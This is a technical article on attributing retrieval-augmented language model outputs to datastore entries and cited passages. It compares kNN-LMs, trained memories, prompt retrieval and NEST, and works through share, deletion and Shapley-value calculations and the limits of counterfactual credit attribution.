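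The last row is the most worrying, because checking whether the cited passage supports the answer is the standard way to verify citations. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from its weights picks a passage that agrees with what it has written, so the citation passes the check. That is a good reason to expect the check to miss such answers in normal use, but it can't fully explain this result. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, none of the 35 answers that came from the weights gave a value that appeared in the edited passage it cited. The checking model should have flagged the contradiction, but it apparently missed the changed numbers.

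Even the best signal is too inaccurate for warnings. At most 45% of the answers it flagged came from the weights, so a reader would see more false alarms than correct ones. It mainly detects whether the model could have produced the value without the passage, and even when the model could, most answers still followed the passage. The signal also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A builder who needs evidence about a prompt-based system can still run the editing test on a sample of its answers.

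### Training a network to replace the search

The third design moves the search from use to training. Cao and colleagues' Memory Decoder starts with an ordinary datastore. For every context in the training text, the builder runs a nearest-neighbour search and saves the resulting distribution, leaving out the context's own entry so that the answer is not always among the neighbours. A small language model then learns to reproduce these distributions. Its training loss for each token is

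β · KL(p_kNN ‖ p_memory) + (1 − β) · [−ln p_memory(true token)].

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution is from the saved one and is zero when they match. The second is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Cao and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight (β = 0.5). After training, the builder can discard the datastore. The memory and the base model process the same text in parallel, and the system mixes their predictions as a kNN-LM does.

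Wei and colleagues' MLP Memory uses almost the same training method with a different network. The network takes as input the base model's vector for the current context instead of the text. Because that vector already summarises the earlier tokens, the network needs no attention and consists only of feed-forward layers. Wei and colleagues found that vectors from about 70% of the way through the base model worked best, whereas a kNN-LM usually takes its keys from the last layer.

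Both networks are faster than searching. With Memory Decoder, predictions took 1.28 times as long as with the base model alone, compared with 1.51 times for prompt-based retrieval and 2.17 times for a kNN-LM. MLP Memory produced its first token 2.5 times faster than a system with five passages in the prompt and 5.6 times faster than a kNN-LM. MLP Memory also stays the same size however much text it learns from. Wei and colleagues give its size as 4 GB when trained on 5 billion tokens, compared with 40 TB for the full datastore.

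Memory Decoder also predicted better than the datastores. With a memory of 124 million weights, GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 13.36 for the smallest model and 10.93 for the largest, both lower than with a kNN-LM. Part of this advantage may come from the keys, since Cao and colleagues trained the memory on distributions from the largest GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same text. The same memory can work with any base model that has the same vocabulary. One memory of half a billion weights lowered the average perplexity of Qwen2.5 models on medical, financial and legal text from 14.30 to 4.06 for the smallest model and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the 72-billion-weight version.

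On question answering, the evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues report these averages over five datasets:

| Base model | Alone | Passages in the prompt | kNN-LM | MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32.81 | 32.94 | 33.16 | 35.38 |
| Mistral | 32.12 | 33.38 | 32.57 | 36.06 |

*From Lookups to Lessons* retrained MLP Memory and Memory Decoder following the original procedures and found much smaller gains than the original papers reported. Across 38,627 questions, MLP Memory corrected 633 of a Mistral model's wrong answers but made 482 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.39 percentage points. Memory Decoder corrected 124 and made 138 wrong. Both memories were baselines for a competing method, so they may have received less tuning than in the original papers, but the results are a reason to test a trained memory on the actual task before relying on it.

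The competing method, ResMem, learns from prompt-based retrieval instead of a datastore. During training, the base model reads retrieved passages, and a separate network learns what to add to the model's output so that the model makes similar predictions without the passages. ResMem corrected 704 answers and introduced 381 new errors. It may have introduced fewer errors partly because its training targets were less extreme. They put at least 95% of their probability on a single token in 24% of cases, compared with 87% for the neighbour distributions.

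Larger memories seem to help more. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei and colleagues trained a memory with 6.9 billion weights and attached it to a model with 410 million. Together they averaged 37.34 on 17 tests, about the same as a single model with 12 billion weights (37.24). Preparing the training targets took one search for each of 207 billion tokens, so this approach makes sense only for a memory that many people will use or that has to last a long time.

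### The lost link to entries

Nobody can trace a trained memory's prediction to individual datastore entries. The saved distributions combine all neighbours that have the same value and keep no identifiers. Training then adjusts shared weights to fit millions of these distributions, so the network has no separate part for the Mahler sentence or any other passage. Deleting a passage from the datastore after training would leave the memory unchanged.

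Searching the old datastore again would show which entries produce the neighbour distribution for the current context. It would not restore the link between the trained memory's prediction and its sources, because the memory only approximates that distribution. In a test on 1,024 contexts from a memory's own training text, Wei and colleagues found that the memory and the datastore agreed on the most likely token 86.62% of the time. In the other cases, the retrieved entries would explain a different prediction from the memory's.

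*Memory Decoder at Scale* reports "stronger traceability to its training data", based on how often the memory reproduces its training text exactly. Given the first eight tokens of an answer from that text, the memory reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same text in the ordinary way. This does not identify the source of an output, and exact reproduction is a risk when the text is copyrighted or private.

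### Which design suits which task

Prompt-based retrieval is the common design in 2026. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) associates it with knowledge-heavy tasks, and kNN-LMs with better perplexity and adaptation to new subjects. Most people who build such systems want them to answer questions, so prompt-based retrieval's reputation on knowledge-heavy tasks has mattered more. It also works with commercial models, needs few searches and lets people read the exact text the model was given. A passage index stays usable when the base model changes, but all of a kNN-LM's keys must be recomputed.

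Retrieval into the prompt is the sensible default for answering questions from documents, for tasks that combine several facts and for any model available only as a service. Its citations are useful as suggestions of what to read, but they are weak evidence that the system relied on a source, which is a problem where that matters, for example in legal or medical work.

A kNN-LM suits a narrower set of tasks. It works best when the text to predict closely resembles the stored text, as with clinical notes or routine correspondence, and when the builder controls the model and can accept slower output. The strongest reason to choose one is needing to know how much each stored passage contributed to each token, or to remove a passage's contribution without retraining.

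A trained memory is worth considering when a model must adapt to a specialised subject and respond quickly, and nobody needs to trace its outputs or delete sources. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wei and colleagues' memories raised the average score on biology, law and finance from 27.90 to 37.89, compared with 31.63 for prompt-based retrieval. Most of that gain came from biology, where the test resembled the memory's training text. In law, the two methods scored almost the same (44.42 and 44.38), so retrieval into the prompt would be the better choice because a lawyer can read the passages.

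## Tracing a token to datastore entries

A trace divides a token's probability among the parts that the mixing formula adds together. This takes simple arithmetic on numbers the system already computed when it made the prediction.

### From probabilities to shares

Suppose the system has output the token y. Dividing each part of the mixing formula by the total, p(y), gives

retrieval share = λ · p_kNN(y) ÷ p(y)

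base model's share = (1 − λ) · p_LM(y) ÷ p(y).

Since p_kNN(y) is itself a sum of weights, the retrieval share can be split further. An entry with value y and weight w has

entry share = λ · w ÷ p(y).

An entry with any other value has a share of zero. The entry shares and the base model's share add up to one.

In the four-entry example, *Carmen* had a probability of 0.340 at λ = 0.25. Entry A, with a weight of 0.474, contributed 0.118 of this, or 34.8%. Entry B contributed 21.1%, and the base model contributed the remaining 44.1%, which the trace cannot link to particular texts.

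A token's retrieval share is above λ exactly when the neighbour distribution gives it more probability than the base model does. If the two probabilities are equal, the share equals λ. The share depends on how λ is tuned as well as on which entries the search finds, so shares from systems with different values of λ are not comparable. In the example, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.65 raises the retrieval share from 55.9% to 87.6% with the same four entries.

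### Shares in five published predictions

For five predictions, Khandelwal and colleagues give both probabilities of the true token and the weights of several neighbours. At λ = 0.25, their figures lead to these shares:

| True token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixture | Retrieval share | Largest entry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *development* (rugby tour) | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.34 | 73% | 73% |
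| *honour* (Anzac Day) | 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.27 | 93% | 93% |
| *1998* (U2 tour) | 0.503 | 0.959 | 0.62 | 39% | 38% |
| *Carmen* (opera singer) | 0.167 | 0.624 | 0.28 | 55% | 32% |
| *develops* (mushroom) | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 60% | 60% |

In the rugby example, almost all of the 73% comes from one sentence, which says that the team's captain, Joseph Warbrick, "had a lasting impact on the" *development* of something. Another entry with the value *development*, from a passage about a series of games with anime and manga adaptations, has a share of less than one in a million.

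The neighbours gave *1998* a probability close to 1, but their share is only 39% because the base model also gave it a high probability. In the mushroom example, retrieval has a high share of a very small probability. A token with a 60% retrieval share can therefore have a high or low probability, so a log should record the probabilities as well as the share.

### Drawing one source at random

A system can also sample from the mixture in a way that gives each token a single source:

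1. Choose the neighbours with probability λ, or the base model with probability 1 − λ.
2. If the choice was the neighbours, pick one retrieved entry at random, with a probability equal to its weight, and copy its value.
3. If the choice was the base model, draw a token from the base model's distribution.

In the four-entry example, this procedure copies *Carmen* from A with probability 0.118 and from B with probability 0.072, and draws it from the base model with probability 0.150. These add up to 0.340, so *Carmen* appears as often as in ordinary sampling. The system can log which entry it copied. A is the source in 34.8% of the runs that produce *Carmen*, and this percentage is its entry share.

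If the sampling method rules out unlikely tokens, the system can start again whenever it draws one of them, and the allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities. The procedure fails if the system sharpens or flattens the mixed distribution before sampling, because the result is no longer a weighted sum of the two original distributions.

The logged source depends partly on chance, so two runs can produce the same sentence and log different sources for it. A token drawn from the base model has no datastore source, even if every neighbour stored that same token. For this reason, each entry's share of the token's probability is also worth logging. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, so there is no random draw to identify a single entry as the source, and only the shares are available.

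### How deleting an entry changes the prediction

Removing entry A lowers the probability of *Carmen* from 0.340 to 0.287. This drop of 0.053 is less than half of the 0.118 that A supplied, because part of A's weight shifts to B, which also has the value *Carmen*.

In general, write P for p_kNN(y). After the system removes an entry with value y and weight w, the other weights add up to 1 − w. Dividing by this total changes P to (P − w) ÷ (1 − w), so p(y) falls by

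λ · w · (1 − P) ÷ (1 − w).

If the entry is the only neighbour with value y, P equals w and p(y) falls by the full amount the entry supplied. If every neighbour has value y, P is 1 and deleting any one of them leaves p(y) unchanged, however large its share. Deleting an entry with a different value raises p(y) by λ · w · P ÷ (1 − w). For example, deleting C, whose value is *opera*, raises the probability of *Carmen* to 0.381, although C supplied none of that token's probability.

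These formulas leave out the neighbour that replaces the removed entry. Suppose the next-nearest entry is at a distance of 3.2. After A is removed, the probability of *Carmen* is 0.297 if that entry's value is also *Carmen*, and 0.274 otherwise. A system that retrieves a few more entries than it uses can calculate this without another search.

The Warbrick sentence supplied 0.25 of the 0.34 probability of *development*. Without it, the probability would be between 0.09 and 0.19. The published weights are too rounded to narrow this range, because the result depends on how the other 1,023 neighbours divide the remaining 0.002 of the weight.

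Under greedy decoding, a small change in probability can change the output. Suppose the base model gives *opera* a probability of 0.30 in the four-entry example. With all four entries, the system outputs *Carmen* (0.340, compared with 0.269 for *opera*). Without A, it outputs *opera* (0.308, compared with 0.287 for *Carmen*). Deleting B instead leaves *Carmen* first. Deleting an entry and decoding again therefore directly tests whether the system needed that entry to produce a word.

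### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Shares leave out C, although it took weight away from *Carmen*. Deletion effects understate the contributions of A and B, because each can partly replace the other. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, accounts for both facts.

An entry's Shapley value is its average credit over all 24 orders in which the four entries can join the neighbour list one at a time. Its credit in each order is the change in p_kNN(*Carmen*) when it joins. For example, in the order C, A, B, D, the probability is 0 with C alone, rises to 0.731 when A joins and 0.814 when B joins, then falls to 0.761 when D joins. In this order, A gets 0.731, B gets 0.083 and D gets −0.052.

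Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, use this rule to divide payments among people who supply data. They chose it because it is the only rule that meets several fairness conditions. The credits add up to the whole result, two entries with identical effects get the same credit, an entry that never changes the result gets nothing, and credits for separate predictions can be added together.

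Multiplying the Shapley values by λ puts them on the same scale as the final probability of 0.340:

| Entry | Value | Amount supplied | Probability of *Carmen* after deletion | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *Carmen* | 0.118 | 0.287 | 0.130 |
| B | *Carmen* | 0.072 | 0.316 | 0.112 |
| C | *opera* | 0 | 0.381 | −0.038 |
| D | *first* | 0 | 0.353 | −0.014 |

The amounts supplied and the Shapley credits both add up to 0.190, the neighbours' part of the probability. Negative credits help identify misleading entries but are awkward for payments, since the owner of C would owe money.

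Shapley values also take much more computation. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) gives exact algorithms for several nearest-neighbour predictors, including one whose score has the same form as p_kNN(y). Exact computation is difficult because the formula divides by the total weight, which varies with the set of neighbours. Lyu and Peng solve this by grouping the sets that have the same total.

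This method is poorly suited to a kNN-LM because it needs weights rounded to a few levels. Most of their experiments used eight levels, which makes the smallest weight at least one-eighth of the largest. In the rugby example, the second entry listed had about 1/8,300 of the Warbrick sentence's weight. They also have a version for unrounded weights, which took 8.5 seconds per query in tests on a related problem with 100,000 data points and five neighbours. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours, so 1,024 neighbours would take about half an hour for one token.

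Sampling random orders is a common shortcut, but it becomes unreliable on large collections. Given the same computing time as the exact method, its ranking of the data points correlated with the exact ranking at 0.93 for 150 points but only 0.34 for 100,000. Shapley values are therefore practical for auditing a few tokens with a small k, while shares take little enough computation to log for every token.

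### TokenShapley: tracing to text in the prompt

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to an ordinary language model that has answered a question from text in its prompt. It builds a small datastore from that text and looks up similar contexts for each token of the answer. It scores a set of entries 1 if their weighted vote favours the answer's token and 0 otherwise, then computes Shapley values from these scores using an algorithm from *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024).

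In all their experiments, only the nearest entry in each set voted. Under this rule, A and B in the four-entry example would each get half the credit for *Carmen*, because either one is enough to win the vote. C and D would get none. The rule uses distance only to rank the entries, so it ignores how much closer A is than B.

Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on QuoteSum, a set of 1,319 answers in which people had marked the source passage for key words. It picked the right passage 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the language model. An earlier method that compares internal vectors scored 76% to 84% when they ran it. But its developers had reported 89% to 90% for two of the three models, so TokenShapley's real advantage on those two may be only about two points. On a second set, with 197 examples, TokenShapley scored 82% to 85%, compared with about 78% in the earlier method's published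 results.

Another test comes closer to showing whether the model used the passage. It removes the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt and measures how far the log probability of the answer falls. On news summaries by Llama 3, removing the sentences TokenShapley scored highest lowered the log probability by 1.01, while removing ContextCite's lowered it by 1.38. ContextCite learns from 64 random removals and has an advantage in this test because it optimises the same measure.

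The model in these experiments wrote its answers without the nearest-neighbour lookup. The lookup stands in for the model, so TokenShapley's values are exact for the lookup but only approximate for the model itself.

### From tokens to sentences and documents

Most people want sources for a sentence or an answer, not for each token. Min and colleagues suggest that a system could credit or pay data owners whenever their text contributes to a prediction. Their examples show only the nearest passage for one word. For *Azkaban*, the prison in the Harry Potter novels, that passage came from another book in the series. Crediting sources for a whole answer requires a rule for combining the traces of its tokens, and the main source can differ depending on the rule.

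In an invented example, a six-token phrase consists of five common words and a date. Document X has a share of 0.20 in each common word and none in the date. Document Y has a share of 0.70 in the date and none in the common words. The datastore raises the date's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 but does not make the common words any more probable.

| Rule | Document X | Document Y |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the shares | 1.00 | 0.70 |
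| Count the tokens where the document has the larger share | 5 | 1 |
| Multiply each share by the gain in log probability, then add | 0 | 0.77 |
| Look only at the date | 0 | 0.70 |

Adding up the shares favours X because the datastore gets a share equal to λ even when it only agrees with the base model. Multiplying each share by the gain, which is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = 1.10 for the date, gives no credit for such agreement, so it better shows where the datastore made a difference. Adding up the shares may still suit a licence that charges for all use of a text, although it favours long documents, which have more entries to retrieve.

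Averaging over a sentence can hide the one token that matters. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the best signal worked better at the disputed value than over the whole sentence. For factual claims, it makes sense to report the traces of names, dates and numbers separately.

To find a document's deletion effect, the system has to remove all its entries at once, because the effects of removing each entry alone may not add up to the total. Suppose A and B come from the same document. Removing A alone lowers the probability of *Carmen* by about 0.05 and removing B alone lowers it by about 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.19. Their shares can be added, and together come to 55.9%.

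Shapley credit depends on what counts as a participant. Entries A and B together get 0.242 when each entry is a participant, but the document containing them gets 0.219 when each document is a participant, because its entries then join the list together. Jia and colleagues treat each owner as one participant when the owner can withdraw all their data at once. This fits a real data market better, but it makes exact Shapley values much harder to compute.

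### NEST: copying whole spans

A token-by-token trace can jump between documents in the middle of a sentence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, avoid much of this by copying several tokens at a time from one source. Their system, NEST, works as follows:

1. Find 40 passages relevant to the prompt and build a temporary datastore from them.
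2. Compute the mixed distribution and take its most probable token.
3. If the neighbours have at least half of the mixing weight, take the highest-weighted entry with that token as its value. Propose a span of up to 64 tokens from its source, starting with that token.
4. Check the proposed tokens together, keep them up to the first one that is too unlikely, and continue from there.

NEST sets the mixing weight from the search results. It divides the squared distance to the nearest entry by the squared distance to the farthest one to get a ratio r. For text based on Wikipedia, the base model's weight is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r − 0.3) ÷ 0.1)). If the nearest entry is much closer than the farthest, with r = 0.2, the base model's weight is 0.27 and the neighbours' weight is 0.73. At r = 0.5, the base model's weight is 0.88 and NEST does not copy a span.

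The check in step 4 is lenient. With the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, NEST keeps a token if its probability is more than 1/40 of the most probable token's. With the 7-billion-weight model, the threshold is 1/4,000. In biographies, the smaller model copied 95.5% of its tokens, in spans averaging 27.9 tokens from the same document. The largest model copied 58.6%, in spans averaging 7.0 tokens.

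Li and colleagues compared NEST with a kNN-LM that used the same 40 passages, and with a system that put three passages in the prompt. These are the results for the 70-billion-weight model:

| Measure | Base model | kNN-LM | NEST | Passages in the prompt | NEST and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 9.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Word overlap with the real continuation | 22.9 | 26.1 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
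| MAUVE, similarity to human text | 88.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| Average on four sets of questions | 44.1 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Factual accuracy of biographies | 34.2 | 36.1 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 59.2 |

NEST did better than the kNN-LM on every measure except MAUVE, but putting passages in the prompt did even better. The first two rows may exaggerate the benefit of all the retrieval methods, because the systems searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia that probably contained the test articles. The gain in biographies is more convincing, and combining NEST with passages in the prompt gave the best result.

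NEST also generated biographies up to 1.8 times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter model alone, because the model can check a whole span in one pass. Li and colleagues measured this one request at a time, against a base model not optimised for speed, so a commercial system might gain less.

A copied span has a definite source, so its citation is easy to verify. But the citation doesn't cover everything that influenced the choice, because several entries may have led to the span's first token and NEST cites only the one with the highest weight. For *Carmen*, that would be the Mahler sentence. The cited passage may also be wrong for the question, and Li and colleagues warn that the output can still contain factual errors.

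Other systems retrieve text only to save time. *DReSD* (Gritta, Xue and Lampouras, 2025) uses nearest-neighbour search to propose tokens, but its checking step preserves the model's own output. It was 19% faster on average than a system that finds its proposals by exact word matching. In such a system, a retrieved passage that matches the output did not influence the wording, so a trace should not list it as a source.

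### A sample trace record

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a model that writes one byte at a time and keeps facts in a separate memory. For each byte, the model can log a line with the number of the fact it used, the position where it stored that fact, and how far the byte's score drops if the fact is erased. A kNN-LM needs a longer record because many entries can contribute to one token.

Saving an eight-byte identifier and a four-byte distance for each of 1,024 neighbours takes about 12 KB per token, or 6 MB for a 500-token answer. The full list is needed to compute deletion effects later. Someone who needs only the shares can keep just the entries whose value matches the output token.

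The following record covers the four-entry example, with greedy decoding and invented document details:

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Output token | *Carmen*, position 12 |
| Base model and datastore | Model version 3, datastore version 18 |
| Search | Completed, k = 4 |
| Temperature and mixing weight | 1 and 0.25 |
| p_LM, p_kNN and p | 0.200, 0.761 and 0.340 |
| Retrieval share | 55.9% |
| Base model's share | 44.1%, not traced |
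| Decoding | Greedy, no single source drawn |
| Base model's own first choice | *opera* (0.300) |

| Entry | Document and token position | Value | Distance | Weight | Entry share | Output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Document 1182, token 3,377 | *Carmen* | 1.0 | 0.474 | 34.8% | *opera* |
| B | Document 407, token 912 | *Carmen* | 1.5 | 0.287 | 21.1% | *Carmen* |
| C | Document 2260, token 58 | *opera* | 2.0 | 0.174 | 0% | *Carmen* |
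| D | Document 95, token 1,640 | *first* | 3.0 | 0.064 | 0% | *Carmen* |

The last column assumes that no new neighbour takes the deleted entry's place.

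## Finding where the trace stops

The sample record for *Carmen* shows that 44.1% of the token's probability is untraced. But it omits other influences, such as the training text that shaped the keys and the sources of earlier words in the same sentence.

### The base model's share

When a system samples from the full mixture with a fixed λ, the average size of the base model's untraced share follows from the formulas. Weighting each token's retrieval share by p(y), the probability that the system outputs it, gives an average retrieval share of

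the sum over all tokens of p(y) × λ · p_kNN(y) ÷ p(y) = λ × the sum of p_kNN(y) = λ.

At λ = 0.25, an average of 75% of each sampled token's probability is untraced, however good the datastore is. Better neighbours change which tokens have a high traced share but not the average, so the average traced share for a whole answer is a poor measure of the datastore's quality. Greedy decoding, or sampling that rules out unlikely tokens, can shift the average.

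A large retrieval share also doesn't prove that the system needed the datastore. In the U2 example, retrieval had a 39% share of *1998*, but the base model would have chosen that token anyway. To find such cases, the builder can set λ to zero at each position and check whether the chosen token stays the same.

### Text that also trained the weights

The trace covers a sentence's entries but not its effect on the weights, which matters if the datastore holds the base model's training text.

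Suppose the sentence behind entry A in the four-entry example was also in the training text, and that the base model, which gives *Carmen* a probability of 0.20, would have given it 0.12 without that sentence. Deleting entry A lowers the final probability from 0.340 to 0.287. If we also retrained the model without the sentence, and the keys and query somehow stayed the same, the final probability would fall to 0.227. The deletion effect is 0.054 and the retraining effect is 0.114, so deletion alone reveals less than half of the sentence's influence.

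The network that Khandelwal and colleagues trained without dropout is an extreme case, because it could predict every token of its training text. If it were the base model and λ were 0.25, the next token of a training passage would have a probability of about 0.75 even if no neighbour supported it.

A builder who has a list of the training texts can look the document up. Without a list, one can switch retrieval off, give the base model the opening of the passage and see whether it continues almost word for word. If it does, the passage or a copy of it almost certainly influenced the weights. If it doesn't, the passage may still have influenced them, because a text can shift a model's predictions without the model being able to recite it. Training-data attribution methods aim to measure that weaker influence.

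### The weights decide which entries are near

The base model also computes the keys and the query, so any text it was trained on can affect which passage gets credit, even if that text was never in the datastore.

If a different model computed the keys and the query for the same four entries, the distances of A and C might swap, putting A at 2.0 and C at 1.0. The stored passages and the base model's distribution would be unchanged, but A's share of *Carmen* would fall from 34.8% to 16.4%, and *opera* would become the neighbours' most probable word.

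Even within one model, changing the layer that supplies the keys can greatly change how much the stored text can affect predictions. When Xu and colleagues switched layers, the best λ fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so the most that the same stored text could add to any token's probability fell by about three quarters.

Min and colleagues found that changing the encoder (the model that computes the keys and queries) made little difference to perplexity. But two encoders can lead to equally good predictions while retrieving different passages, so similar perplexity doesn't show which sources should get credit.

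To test this directly, the builder can take a sample of the datastore that includes the cited documents, recompute its keys with a second model that has the same vocabulary, and retune the temperature. If the same documents still have the largest shares, the credit doesn't depend on how one encoder measures similarity. The second model should have different training data if possible, because two models trained on much the same text may agree for that reason alone.

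### Copies and quotations

When two documents contain the same passage, they split the credit, and deleting either one changes little. Suppose a search returns two identical copies with the value *Carmen*, both at a distance of 1.0, and an entry with the value *opera* at 2.5. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With λ = 0.25 and a base-model probability of 0.20, the results are:

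| Copies in the datastore | Probability of *Carmen* | Share of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.375 | 30% |
| One | 0.354 | 58% |
| None | 0.150 | – |

Deleting one copy lowers the probability by 0.021, but deleting both lowers it by 0.225, assuming no new neighbours take their place. Someone who tested each copy separately would conclude that neither mattered much.

Real copies rarely have exactly equal weights. A key depends on all the preceding text in the model's context, so a sentence quoted in a different article has a somewhat different key.

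Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured a similar problem with documents in a model's prompt. They used questions about long PDFs in which a benchmark had marked where the answer was. For 19.5% of the questions, a needed fact also appeared elsewhere in the document, and a human review suggested that the true rate was closer to a third. In a separate test on questions chosen partly because such copies existed, they covered the marked place and asked again. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once every known copy was covered. There were only 25 to 32 such answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

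ContextCite, which estimates credit from random removals, also split the credit among copies. The marked passage got about a third of the score it would have had without copies, while all the copies together got about as much as a single passage normally does. Yuan and colleagues point out that removing copies cannot show which one the model read. A kNN-LM has an advantage here because its log records the weight of every copy it retrieved.

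The log still can't show who wrote a passage first. The Anzac Day entry matched the test article almost word for word, so the wording in one article probably came from the other, or both used the same source. A trace ends at the document in the datastore, even if that document quotes someone else.

A search for long runs of identical tokens will find exact copies, but restated facts are harder to find. When Yuan and colleagues searched for a fact's key words and numbers, they found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the pages they found had one, because a figure like "41%" occurs in many unrelated places. Having a model check the candidates raised the 25% to 50% but lowered the 88% to 47%. Once the copies are known, the builder can add up their shares and delete them together.

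### Entries that the search missed

Approximate search can miss an entry closer to the query than any it returns. Suppose a fifth entry, E, has the value *Carmen* and a distance of 0.8, but is in a cluster that Faiss did not search. An exact search for four neighbours would have returned E and dropped D. E would then have had the largest share of *Carmen*, at 26%, but it has none in the actual trace.

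This misleads only a reader who takes the trace for a list of the most similar passages in the collection.

Good output does not show that the search found those passages. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that image classification accuracy barely changed even when the search missed 60% of the true nearest neighbours. The quality of answers from prompt-based retrieval was similarly stable. In Xu and colleagues' tests, using exact neighbours made almost no difference to perplexity. A slightly more distant entry with the same value is usually just as useful for prediction, but using it for tracing may lead to a different document with a different owner.

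The builder can measure the problem by running exact searches for a few hundred tokens and counting how many of the true neighbours the normal search found. Xu and colleagues made exact search feasible by splitting the datastore into parts, searching each part and combining the results. Rare tokens, which Nishida and colleagues found hardest to retrieve, should be measured separately.

### Earlier tokens steer later ones

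Each token the system writes becomes part of the context for the next one. A source that supplied an early word can therefore influence all the words that follow without appearing in their traces.

In an invented example, the system continues the sentence "The theatre reopened with" by naming an opera and then its composer. A local history in the datastore raises the probability of *Carmen* from 0.20 to 0.60, and the remaining probability goes to *Tosca*. After *Carmen*, the system writes *Bizet* with a probability of 0.99. The trace for *Bizet* lists passages about the composer but not the local history, even though deleting the local history lowers the probability that the text mentions Bizet from 0.59 to 0.20.

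Retrieval may make such effects last longer. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* notes that language models can often recover from a bad stretch of text by relying on more recent words. It suggests that a datastore could interfere with this recovery, because the search may find passages that resemble the mistake, which would make similar text more likely. The paper did not test this hypothesis.

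To detect this kind of influence, the builder has to delete the source and generate the whole text again. Recomputing the probabilities of the existing words is not enough, because *Bizet* would still follow *Carmen* and its probability would hardly change.

### Counterfactual credit attribution

Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, propose a definition of credit that can apply to a whole text. They start from the principle that a human author who doesn't acknowledge an earlier work should have been able to produce their own without knowing about it. They quote a US Supreme Court opinion that imagines two poets independently writing the same poem and counts both poems as original.

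Counterfactual credit attribution applies to any system that outputs content together with a list of credited sources. Across the runs in which the system does not credit a given source, its outputs must have nearly the same distribution as they would if that source had never been in its collection. This must hold for every source except those the system always credits.

Two numbers, ε and δ, define "nearly". For any set of possible outputs, the probability in one case can be at most e^ε times the probability in the other, plus δ. If both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical.

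A support vector machine meets this strictest version. It is a classifier that separates two groups of points with a boundary as far as possible from both. Only some of the points, the support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. The system can credit only those, because removing any other point leaves the boundary unchanged. Crediting every source would also satisfy the definition, but such a list would be useless.

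A kNN-LM that draws one source at random for each token comes close to the strictest version but does not meet it. In the four-entry example, *Carmen* has a probability of 0.252 in the runs that do not copy from entry A, and 0.287 after A is deleted. These probabilities differ because deleting A shifts all of its weight to the other neighbours, while ignoring the runs that copied A also shifts some of that weight to the base model.

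Livni and colleagues studied training, where the whole model has one list of credits. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies the definition to a trained model that consults a collection such as a datastore, so each output has its own list. Cohen and Zhang acknowledge that this leaves out the training data.

Combining the lists of sources credited for each token does not always credit a whole text adequately. In the theatre example, the combined list would include the local history. But Cohen and Zhang prove that a system can satisfy the strictest version of the definition at every token and still violate even a very loose version for the text as a whole.

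The proof uses one document and two-letter texts. The first letter is *a* with a small probability, here 0.1, and *b* otherwise. The document does not affect this choice and gets no credit for it. If the first letter is *a*, then half the time the system with the document writes *a* second and credits the document, and the other half it writes *b* without credit. Without the document, it would always write *b* second. If the first letter is *b*, the system always writes *a* second, with or without the document, and credits the document whenever it is present.

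| Text | Probability with the document | Credits the document? | Probability without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.05 | No | 0.10 |
| *ba* | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 |

The whole text can break the rule even when each step follows it, as it does here. Every text that doesn't credit the document is *ab*, but a system without the document would write *ab* only 10% of the time. The first letter affects whether the document gets credit later, so looking only at uncredited texts excludes everything that begins with *b*. Lowering that 10% probability can make the mismatch arbitrarily large.

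The theorem does not show that every system fails in this way. Cohen and Zhang leave open whether some simple condition on the credits for each token would guarantee proper credit for the text.

They also prove a limit on adding credit to an existing model. The crediting system can only query the model, and it must leave the model's output unchanged, meet the definition with δ = 0 and credit sources no more often than necessary. In the worst case, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text. The proof uses models that write random bits, except that after one secret sequence the document changes the odds of the last bit. A correct crediting system would reveal the sequence, because it would credit the document only for prompts that could still lead to that sequence. Finding a secret 50-bit sequence by querying the model directly takes on the order of 2^50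 queries, or about a million billion.

Crediting sources in a kNN-LM may still be feasible, because its builder can inspect the entries and their weights. Cohen and Zhang also use the example to question the definition. The document makes a difference only after a sequence that almost never occurs, yet the system has to credit it in a fixed fraction of texts, however long they are. They suggest that allowing δ above zero might solve the problem.

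### Is attribution built in?

Min and colleagues say that a datastore offers "inherent attributions", because anyone can see which entries contribute to a prediction. They contrast this with methods that estimate the influence of training text afterwards, which lack such guarantees and are hard to scale. The objection is that the visible entries are only part of what caused the output.

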